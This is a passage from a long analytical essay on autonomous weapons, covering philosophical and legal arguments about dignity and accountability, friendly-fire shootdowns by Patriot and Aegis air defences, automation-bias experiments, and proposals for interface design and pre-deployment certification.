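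Accountability depends on whoever judged that the desert was empty. Herders or refugees may enter it, and Wood accepts that some anti-tank weapons could mistake farm or construction machinery for armour. At the 2025 meeting, Ireland suggested that weapons might need less direct control where few civilians are present. Human Rights Watch replied that once weapons exist, they tend to spread and armed forces tend to misuse them, so a weapon meant for the desert may end up in a town. This is a good reason to make armies justify where they use such a weapon, but it does not show that using it in a desert is wrong.

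### An anti-personnel weapon that halves civilian deaths

Suppose soldiers patrolling a town would kill 100 civilians during a campaign, while an autonomous weapon that identifies and shoots enemy fighters would kill 50, but nobody would be responsible for those deaths.

The dignity objection applies fully to this weapon because it picks out human beings from data about their clothes, shape or movements and kills them. The objection covers the fighters the weapon identifies correctly as well as the civilians it mistakes for fighters.

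But 50 civilians are alive who would otherwise be dead. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, whom Heller quotes, thinks most people would rather have a good robot in control than a bad human who would kill someone undeserving. Town residents who did not know whether they would be killed would have a strong reason to choose the weapon.

That reasoning assumes the weapon halves everyone's risk, but it might shift the risk to different people. Nervous soldiers may mostly shoot drivers who approach a checkpoint too fast, whereas the weapon may mostly shoot people carrying long tools. A gardener who was fairly safe around the soldiers would be in more danger from the weapon, even though civilian deaths had fallen by half overall.

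### Heller on idealised soldiers

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, and keeps fear and anger out of every decision. Real soldiers are tired and frightened, and they tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe.

In one study Heller cites, trained officers from a ship's anti-aircraft unit judged how much of a threat approaching aircraft posed in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. They gave more weight to evidence that supported their final conclusions and ignored how reliable their sources were. Experience and training made almost no difference. People in such jobs may also have to supervise automated defences, so the result is relevant to how much their supervision is worth.

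Heller replies that the dignity argument would condemn most modern killing. The people under a bomber at 25,000 feet are as faceless to its crew as they would be to a machine. A helicopter crew can release a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, to attack any submarine within its range. American drone operators have killed groups of men whose names they did not know because the men behaved like militants. Human approval also does not guarantee much consideration. The Lieber Institute's article reports that Israeli operators in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender targeting system suggested.

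Someone who cares about dignity can accept these comparisons and condemn those practices too. Strikes on unidentified men drew much criticism, so they are a poor example of a practice people accept. Critics also point out that a soldier can refuse an order to murder civilians. Heller thinks that soldiers obey such orders far more often than they refuse, and that programmers could stop a weapon from attacking anyone it identified as a civilian. That safeguard would work against a rogue officer, but a government that wanted a massacre could leave it out.

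Heller recommends replacing human control with what the engineer Mary Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the battle, while there was time to think, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

This would reduce mistakes caused by panic, but people also make fatal mistakes when no one is shooting at them. The officers who supplied the coordinates for the school in Minab were working from an outdated database. Certification also seems to be an earlier form of human control. Australia and Germany said in 2025 that people could exercise much of the necessary control before a weapon selects its target. Human Rights Watch insisted on control at the time of the attack, because surroundings can change quickly and someone has to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. That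 is a serious objection to certifying a weapon for use in a crowded town, but a weak objection to certifying an interceptor for use on the open sea.

Heller's comparison is uneven because he compares today's soldiers with machines he expects in the future. That doesn't matter for the anti-personnel weapon in the town, which is assumed to save lives. The remaining disagreement is about values, and Heller admits that he cannot rebut someone who thinks avoiding dehumanisation matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths.

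Heller takes another objection more seriously, that weapons that spare soldiers and civilians may make democratic governments more willing to go to war. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

### Wood's bomb and drone

Critics often say that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Wood replies that the rule of distinction, like the other rules of international humanitarian law, binds attackers and not their equipment. A bomb can't distinguish soldiers from civilians either, yet armies may lawfully drop one on a military target.

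Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Most people inside are military, but five to ten are civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. He supposes that the building is important enough for the law to tolerate up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. It will kill all the soldiers, and also three to five civilians, because it will mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

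Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and normally must, because the rule on precautions requires attackers to minimise civilian harm. Every civilian the drone kills would also have been killed by the bomb, so nobody in the building is worse off. This makes his case for the drone stronger than the case for the weapon in the town, which might have killed people the soldiers would have spared.

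One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, but the drone targets the cleaner. Wood asks who has broken the law. The attacker directed the drone at the command centre, as they would have directed the bomb, and did not want the cleaner dead in either case. The drone is not an agent, so it cannot break the law itself. Anyone who accepts the bomb therefore has to explain why the attacker is wrong to choose the drone.

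One possible explanation is that each burst of gunfire is a separate attack on a particular person, and a human must judge each one. Article 36's insistence on limiting an attack in space and time offers some support for this, although a single building is already a narrow limit. The dignity argument offers another explanation, because only the drone singles out the cleaner. But few people in the cleaner's place would choose certain death from the bomb to avoid being singled out.

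Comparing the drone only with the bomb may also be a mistake, since a raid by soldiers might kill fewer civilians than either. The argument also depends on the attacker knowing roughly how the drone will behave. Wood sets aside weapons that keep learning until their users can no longer predict what they will do, which are among the weapons critics fear most.

In Wood's example somebody remains responsible. The drone's mistakes are predictable, so he attributes them to the choices of the person who sent it.

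### Responsibility for the remaining deaths

The weapon in the town kills 50 civilians, and nobody is responsible for their deaths. Heller points out that often nobody is criminally responsible when soldiers kill civilians either. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough. A soldier who destroys an ambulance that he honestly believes is a tank has not committed a war crime. If the soldier has committed no crime, the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent or punish one.

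Heller cites an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification. If all those mistakes were honest, no court could convict anyone for 70 of the soldiers' 100 killings, compared with 50 for the weapon. He also cites an estimate of 50 per cent for Afghanistan alone, which would make the two numbers equal. Neither estimate measures how many of the mistakes were honest, so this doesn't prove that the weapon leaves fewer deaths unpunished, but it does show that critics can't assume soldiers would leave fewer.

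Accountability, however, involves more than convictions. A soldier who makes an honest mistake can tell an investigator what they saw, and can be retrained or removed from duty. The soldier's government may also owe compensation. Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the GGE, told Reuters that some people want new rules to close "supposed accountability gaps" because IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, according to ThePrint. But a state that uses a machine still has those obligations.

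If the army knows that the weapon halves civilian deaths, it is also hard to see how nobody could be answerable for the deaths that remain. If the army knows that the weapon will kill about 50 civilians, somebody must have measured its errors, and somebody must have decided that 50 deaths were acceptable. That person may have committed no crime, but can be made to defend the decision. There would be nobody to question only if nobody understood the weapon's errors, and then the army would have no good grounds for claiming that the weapon saves lives.

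Human Rights Watch and IHRC would close the accountability gap by making meaningful control a legal requirement. A commander could be criminally liable for using a weapon without it, even if the weapon caused no unlawful harm. Courts would have someone to try, but they could also punish a commander who chose the weapon because it would save 50 people.

A government could instead name an officer who must approve each deployment, keep records of the weapon's mistakes, and withdraw it if it kills more civilians than its tests predicted. Victims' families would have someone to question, and the officer would be at fault for ignoring bad results but not for an error that nobody could have foreseen. This would not satisfy Leveringhaus, because the weapon would still select the people it killed.

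## How operators and automated air defences make errors together

Crews of automated air defences rarely see what they shoot at, because the target is usually miles away and it is often dark. They have to judge the computer's conclusion about the target mainly from other outputs of the same equipment. How well they can supervise the weapon therefore depends heavily on the human-machine interface, which is the set of displays, controls and alerts they use to understand and direct the weapon.

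### What an interface has to do

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reviewed research on this problem for the US Army. Hawley, a psychologist, had worked on the Patriot air-defence system since the late 1970s. The report describes the operators of such systems as supervisors who set a computer's goals, watch it work and step in when something goes wrong. They need to notice what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next.

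Suppose the software labels an object on radar as a hostile missile. The crew needs to see the label, the reasons for it, and how closely the object matches the description of a missile, because a weak match deserves less trust. If the software relied partly on the lack of a friendly identification signal, a crew that knows the signal has been failing all week can discount that evidence. The crew also needs time to check other sources and a control that stops the launch.

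Hawley and colleagues add that operators should get immediate, clear feedback on the effect of each command, and should always know whether they or the computer is responsible for an action. Automatic equipment can also mask its own faults by compensating for them until it is too late to act, so it should signal clearly when it is drifting towards failure.

These requirements compete with one another. A full explanation takes time to read, and a ballistic missile may leave the operator only seconds. Even motivated operators also struggle to keep their attention on a screen for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) quotes an American general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

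In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley complains that automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to approve each step, and the experience gave the Army great confidence in the mode.

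### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), describes the sequence of events.

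The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's software classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at their battery, sent an IFF query and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed against such a missile.

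The Tornado failed to reply for two reasons. Its equipment for answering encrypted queries had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

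The crew had about one minute according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The two sources may have measured from different moments. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile.

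### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone made them ready again.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference on 2 April caused the radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command centre, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, a type that steers itself at the end of its flight, found no ballistic missile at the predicted location. It homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

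The official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's version. US Central Command found that two Patriot batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the centre had then ordered the launch of two interceptors. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which sounds more like Hawley's version. If the director gave an order to fire, the main error was about the target, but if the director meant only to prepare, there was also an error about what the weapon would do next.

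Central Command also found that the second battery's report had made everyone more confident that the track was a missile. This would have been sensible if the two batteries' errors had been independent. If each wrongly reported a missile once in 1,000 tracks, both would then be wrong about the same track only once in a million. But if the same interference or software flaw misleads both batteries, the second report adds almost no evidence.

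### What the American reviews blamed

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war were against friendly aircraft. In his 2007 report, Hawley traced both shootings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers had not fully fixed the problem, and warnings about it had not reached the training courses, so crews still believed that Patriot would not mistake a plane for a missile.

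The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and gave crews no practice in using judgement. It called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

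Hawley had warned of such problems in an early version of the 2005 report, drafted in 1992. He recalls one of the Army's investigators saying that this draft had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley has some interest in showing that his unheeded warnings were right, but the British inquiry, which was separate from his work, also blamed training that taught crews to trust the system.

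The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, named three shortcomings. The encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. American air defences shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

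That ratio makes alarms from even very accurate software hard to trust. If Patriot had wrongly classified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, as well as nine real ones. Roughly three alarms in ten would have been false. An operator told that the software classified 99.99 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly could easily conclude that nearly every alarm was real.

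Patriot did well against the threat it was deployed to stop. Its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Fifteen years earlier, a US Navy crew had made almost the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

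The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis recorded. Crew members had said that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The recordings showed it climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian IFF code. One sailor had also picked up a military code and linked it to the airliner, although the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Word spread through the command centre that the contact was an F-14 fighter. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, and the captain ordered the crew to fire.

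Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part in the error. Once people expected an attack, they interpreted new information to fit that expectation.

The Vincennes's computer held the right data, but the display made it harder to use. The large screens did not show an aircraft's altitude beside its symbol, so someone had to read it from a small separate panel. They had to compare successive readings during a gun battle to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that software decisions by procurement officials and contractors were central to the Vincennes shooting, as they were to the Patriot ones, though it accepts that human error mattered too.

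The Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew disbelieved or overlooked correct data. Telling operators to be more sceptical of computers might therefore have helped in Kuwait but not in the Strait of Hormuz. Hawley reviewed two decades of the Army's documents on how people work with Patriot and found no mention of the Vincennes, although specialists had discussed the case widely.

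### The Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Aegis was also involved when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets over the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024. The Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which had launched its first strikes on Yemen's Houthi rebels a few hours earlier. The Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected.

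Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's inquiry into an incident in which the Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets, killing nobody. People on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still on their way back to the carrier, and the ship's system listed them as "unknown". The Gettysburg's crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired. Its two aviators saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. A second missile passed within one or two aircraft lengths of the other jet. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

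The words "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio. The officer on battle watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. By then, an order could not have saved either jet, since both launches came within about a minute, but it might have mattered if the Gettysburg had kept firing.

The Gettysburg's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Its IFF system failed repeatedly, and its link for sharing data with other ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on duty did not know the IFF system was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was also having problems. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and by December 2025 it had spent more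 than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

A working IFF system would have identified the jets as friendly. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" available to the crew should also have shown this, and the inquiry called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense (2025) adds that investigators blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology.

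The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. One official told the inquiry that the group never had a chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The brief public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, but omits the faulty equipment. The Navy also redacted much of the inquiry, including many of its conclusions.

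In a larger friendly-fire incident on 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E jets while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) was published the next day, too early to establish what part software played.

### Experiments on automation bias

The inquiries point to automation bias. Unlike a single accident, experiments can show how common it is, because researchers know the right answer and can compare people who have a computer's help with people who don't.

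In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students use a simplified flight simulator. All of them had instruments that were always right, and half also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention and gave advice that was usually right. When the computer missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

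Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found something similar in a 1998 study of 25 airline pilots. In a simulator, the pilots shut down an engine after receiving a false message that it was on fire, although no other instrument supported the message. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had never appeared. This may be relevant to inquiries, since investigators rely partly on what operators remember seeing.

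Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 argument for an accommodating definition, and Lauren Kahn published a much larger study in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference.

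The participants were members of the public who were not under missile attack and would not have to live with the consequences of a mistake. Knowing about AI in general is different from knowing how a particular weapon fails. Even so, the pattern is uncomfortably close to the Patriot case, in which crews knew enough to operate the system confidently but had not learned when its classifications were unreliable.

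Greater reliability does not necessarily solve the problem. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment by Ericka Rovira and others in which more reliable automation did more damage when it failed. They also cite evidence that people who have seen a machine fail are slow to trust it again. An operator may therefore trust a good system too much until its first serious error and too little afterwards.

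Together, these experiments are good evidence that automation bias affects even experienced people. They don't measure how often it causes a wrongful attack. A student who ignores an instrument has little at stake, while the members of a missile crew may be protecting their own lives, which could make them more careful or quicker to fire.

### Sorting the causes

The table divides the causes of the four shootings into five kinds.

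| Cause | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 | Super Hornets, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine misclassification | Software labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile | Software reported a missile that was either false or the jet itself | None: the recorded data were correct | IFF faults left friendly jets listed as "unknown" |
| Display | Crew saw a missile symbol and had no wider picture of the airspace | Director may have had no reminder that the batteries were in automatic mode | Altitude was not beside the aircraft's symbol | Sailors on duty did not know that IFF had failed |
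| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Same | Crew was poorly prepared for the stress of combat | Ship had little practice with the carrier's group |
| Time pressure | About a minute, or under ten seconds | Seconds | About seven minutes, during a gun battle | Two launches within about a minute |
| Rules of engagement | Allowed self-defence against an apparent anti-radiation missile | A "ready" order was enough to let automatic batteries fire | Allowed the captain to fire before an attack | Not a prominent cause in the public findings |

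Some causes don't fit any of the five. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, the battery lacked its communications equipment, and planners had routed returning aircraft without considering where the Patriot batteries were. Better software at the battery would not have fixed the Tornado's IFF equipment, though narrower criteria might have kept the system from classifying the aircraft as a missile.

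Investigators also cannot give each cause a percentage of the blame. According to the Ministry of Defence, a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado, and a delay in firing probably would have too. The crew could not have fired if the rules had required permission from a headquarters that knew where the friendly aircraft were. Removing any one of these causes might have saved the two men, so an investigator who names a main cause is partly choosing which cause to correct.

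Misclassification led to a launch only because the training and the rules allowed it to. A crew can question a label if it knows that the software makes mistakes and is allowed to wait. Time pressure also depended partly on training and rules. A real anti-radiation missile would have left the battery in Kuwait very little time, but its training discouraged it from using even that. More time might not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, because it kept interpreting new information to fit the attack it expected.

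In a 2021 study of accidents like these, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts concluded that automation had already made human control of air defences less meaningful. But inquiries mostly study launches that went wrong, and seldom count the times an operator overruled a wrong classification or survived by trusting a correct one. These four cases can therefore show how supervision fails, but not how often.

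## Whether to repair the interface or prohibit the weapon

When crews supervise a weapon badly, an armed force can improve the displays, controls and alerts, or it can stop using the weapon. The case for repair has three premises:

1. The fault lies in the human-machine interface and not in the weapon's autonomy as such.
2. The armed force can correct the fault at an acceptable cost.
3. The repaired weapon would protect people better than withdrawing it would.

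Therefore the armed force should repair the interface and keep the weapon.

Official documents more often contain parts of this argument than all of it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that in 2019 the GGE listed "readily understandable human-machine interfaces and controls" among possible ways to reduce risk, along with rigorous testing and training. The United States has recommended such interfaces to the group several times. But recommending clear interfaces is compatible with either keeping a badly supervised weapon in use while engineers improve its interface or banning it until they finish.

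Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 definition of meaningful human control fits the argument for repairing the interface well. It includes design, testing and training as parts of human control, which implies that better design can restore control lost through bad design.

The case for repair depends heavily on what "interface" includes. If it means only the equipment at the operator's console, the repair may be cheap, but the air-defence accidents had other causes too. If it also includes training, staffing and the rules for opening fire, nearly all of those accidents involved a faulty interface, but repairing it means reforming the whole unit. An advocate who uses the broad definition to explain the accidents and the narrow one to estimate the cost of repair hasn't shown that the repair is affordable.

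Redesigning the interface can help. Puscas, who wrote the study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes research on reconnaissance drones whose operators cared more about pointing the camera than steering the aircraft. Designers therefore concentrated on interfaces that freed operators from controlling roll, pitch and yaw.

Improving the display, however, would not satisfy people who think it wrong for a machine to select which human beings to kill. They object to the autonomy itself, no matter how well the operator can follow what the machine is doing. The argument for repairing the interface therefore applies much better to a missile interceptor than to a weapon that targets people.

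### The American rules on interfaces

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes much of the repair approach policy. The 2012 version required an interface that trained operators could readily understand, with traceable feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The January 2023 revision kept the requirement that trained operators be able to readily understand the interface.

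The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the realistic tests required by the directive must show that the weapon will stop its attack, or get more input from the operator, if it can't finish within the time and area the commander intended. Testers must also evaluate the weapon again after any change in how it operates, including changes that result from machine learning.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and senior officials review it again before it enters service. Supervised defences for crewed ships and bases are among the exceptions, so the ship's gun does not need these reviews, although the rules on interfaces and testing still apply to it.

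The directive sets no minimum time for an operator's decision and no maximum rate of wrongful attacks. According to Puscas, Patriot operators in 2003 had ten seconds to veto a launch. An operator who understood the screen perfectly could have had too little time to question it, and the system would still have satisfied the directive's wording on interfaces.

The White House ordered the update to the directive on 5 June 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. CSIS wants the definition of a weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The interface rules might then cover platforms such as Maven, which some users expected to warn them about outdated intelligence.

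NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that some Democrats in Congress feared the update would weaken safety protocols. Horowitz, who had worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Armed forces have good reasons to want reliable weapons, but a reliable weapon can still be hard to supervise, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people may cope worse with its rare failures.

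### Certifying the weapon beforehand

Mary Cummings, the engineer who proposed "meaningful human certification", would rely much less on the operator during an attack. Her 2019 essay in Technology and Society, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, draws on her experience as a US Navy fighter pilot. She thinks a person under time pressure, with too much information and lives at stake, is poorly placed to exercise control. Even an attentive person, she adds, takes half a second to react to a problem.

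She supports this with two disasters in which people were fully involved. In 1994, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters didn't know. One investigation found 130 human errors. In 1999, an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates.

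Cummings proposes certification at two levels. Senior people would first decide whether a target is legitimate and under what conditions a weapon may attack it. The weapon's makers and the armed force would then have to prove in objective, rigorous tests that the weapon identifies such targets significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. The weapon would also have to respond better to unexpected events and respect the rules of engagement. If a weapon ever met this standard, Cummings thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it.

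She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already qualifies when used against fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she considered machine vision far too unreliable for moving targets, which were also the ones people most often got wrong.

The embassy bombing is a problem for the proposal because the mistake happened during the calm, advance selection of targets that Cummings wants to rely on. She accepts that such mistakes occur but replies that the line of accountability is at least clear. That is true in principle, but clear accountability would not have saved the journalists or the children in Minab.

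The comparison with people also depends on their equipment. Suppose crews with an old display misidentify 4 aircraft in 1,000, crews with a redesigned display misidentify 1, and an autonomous weapon misidentifies 2. The weapon passes the test against the first crews but fails against the second. A manufacturer could therefore win certification by comparing its product with crews using a bad interface. A fair test would give the crews the best interface available.

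Cummings acknowledges that nobody had worked out how to certify military or civilian systems. Engineers could not predict when a machine-vision program would make a mistake, especially in conditions it had never met. Her low opinion of machine vision is probably more outdated than this point, because a program can make fewer mistakes without the rest becoming easier to predict.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also want to move people away from controlling individual attacks. They think "control" suits machines with little autonomy and makes commanders micromanage more autonomous ones. Their model is mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the details. An interface for this would have to convey the commander's intentions and limits clearly, and an approve button would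 matter less.

Mission command relies on subordinates who understand why they received an order. Hepworth and colleagues concede that machines satisfy several of its principles in some contexts but not in others. A lieutenant who is ordered to attack a map reference and finds a wedding party there knows that the captain didn't intend to attack it. Before a commander relies on a machine in the same way, someone has to show that it would also detect when a target doesn't match the purpose of the order.

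### What an interface depends on

According to Puscas, an interface must let operators observe what the system is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it to do something else. A good screen helps with all three, but she argues that nobody can sensibly judge an interface in isolation, because what an operator understands from a screen depends on what they already know.

Operators need an accurate mental model of the system before they use it. Puscas cites research on automated cars that found a particular danger between partial and high automation. Drivers crashed when they believed the car was doing more of the driving than it was. A mode indicator might help, but only if drivers have learned what each mode leaves them to do. People also carry over habits from older equipment, so a redesigned console can mislead experienced operators in ways it would not mislead recruits.

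The official demand for "readily understandable" interfaces carries its own risk, because designers may take it as a demand for simplicity. One expert told Puscas that colours and font sizes were "not the place to start". Many specialists think a tidy display of a complicated process merely hides its complexity. A Patriot screen that showed a single clear symbol for an anti-radiation missile was easy to read, but it didn't show the crew how broad the criteria behind the symbol were.

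Boredom is harder to reduce through design. The British Ministry of Defence has suggested giving operators objects to search for or anomalies to explore, and some designers suggest messages that prompt operators to check the system. The engineer Mica Endsley told Puscas that operators need meaningful tasks. Providing these may mean assigning people some work that a machine could do, which an armed force short of staff will not want to do.

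Puscas also describes what researchers call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further. The better the automation, the more people depend on it and the worse they do when it fails. Two hypothetical cases show how much this matters. In both, a system initially misclassifies 10 aircraft in 1,000, and its operators catch 8 of those errors and miss 2.

- Engineers cut the misclassifications to 2 in 1,000. Operators now trust the system more and catch only 30 per cent of its errors, so 1.4 get through on average. The improvement was worthwhile, though much smaller than the engineers might have expected.
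- Engineers cut the misclassifications only to 5 in 1,000, and the operators' catch rate falls just as far. Now 3.5 get through, and the better software has made the whole system worse.

Nobody can tell which case applies by testing the software alone.

Explanations from the software may help operators decide when to distrust it. Puscas distinguishes explanations given after the event, which can improve training and later decisions, from displays that show the system's reasoning as it happens. During an attack, only the live display is much use, and operators have to find time to read it. The most powerful machine-learning models also tend to be the hardest to explain. If the system keeps learning in the field, operators who trained on an earlier version may have to supervise one that behaves differently.

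### How a small role came to seem normal

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts raise a more basic objection, that decades of automation in air defence have reduced operators to a minimal role and made that role seem normal. If they are right, a series of small repairs could entrench the problem, because each would imply that a few seconds of supervision is acceptable as long as the display is good.

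In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) explains how such a norm can develop. Where governments don't regulate how people work with machines, everyday practice shapes what armed forces consider appropriate. Horowitz and Scharre treat the lack of controversy over missile defences as evidence that a definition ought to fit them, but Bode and Watts's account suggests that people may simply have got used to these systems.

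Habit can't be the whole explanation, since much of the pressure on operators comes from the enemy's weapons. A missile that first appears on radar 20 kilometres away and flies at 900 metres a second arrives in about 22 seconds. Armed forces had more choice about whether to use the same fast procedures around many friendly aircraft, and habit better explains why Patriot crews did so.

In her 2025 brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Bode denies that the problems of working with machines are "straightforward problems to solve". Military planners often divide tasks according to what people and machines each do well, but Bode cites research showing that this creates new weaknesses. When a machine takes over the tracking, for instance, a person is left to watch the machine, which people do badly. She concludes that decisions emerge from the interaction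 between people and machines, which she calls "distributed agency", so an operator who is formally in charge may be "ornamental".

This is a good reason to doubt that new screens will be enough, but a weaker reason to prohibit the weapons. The brief reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. It recommends repairs in the broad sense, namely that armed forces map where people still make decisions, judge which arrangements are acceptable, and write guidelines and train staff accordingly. Bode would worry less about a machine that processes data than about one that nominates targets. Because she wrote both works, the second is not independent support for the first.

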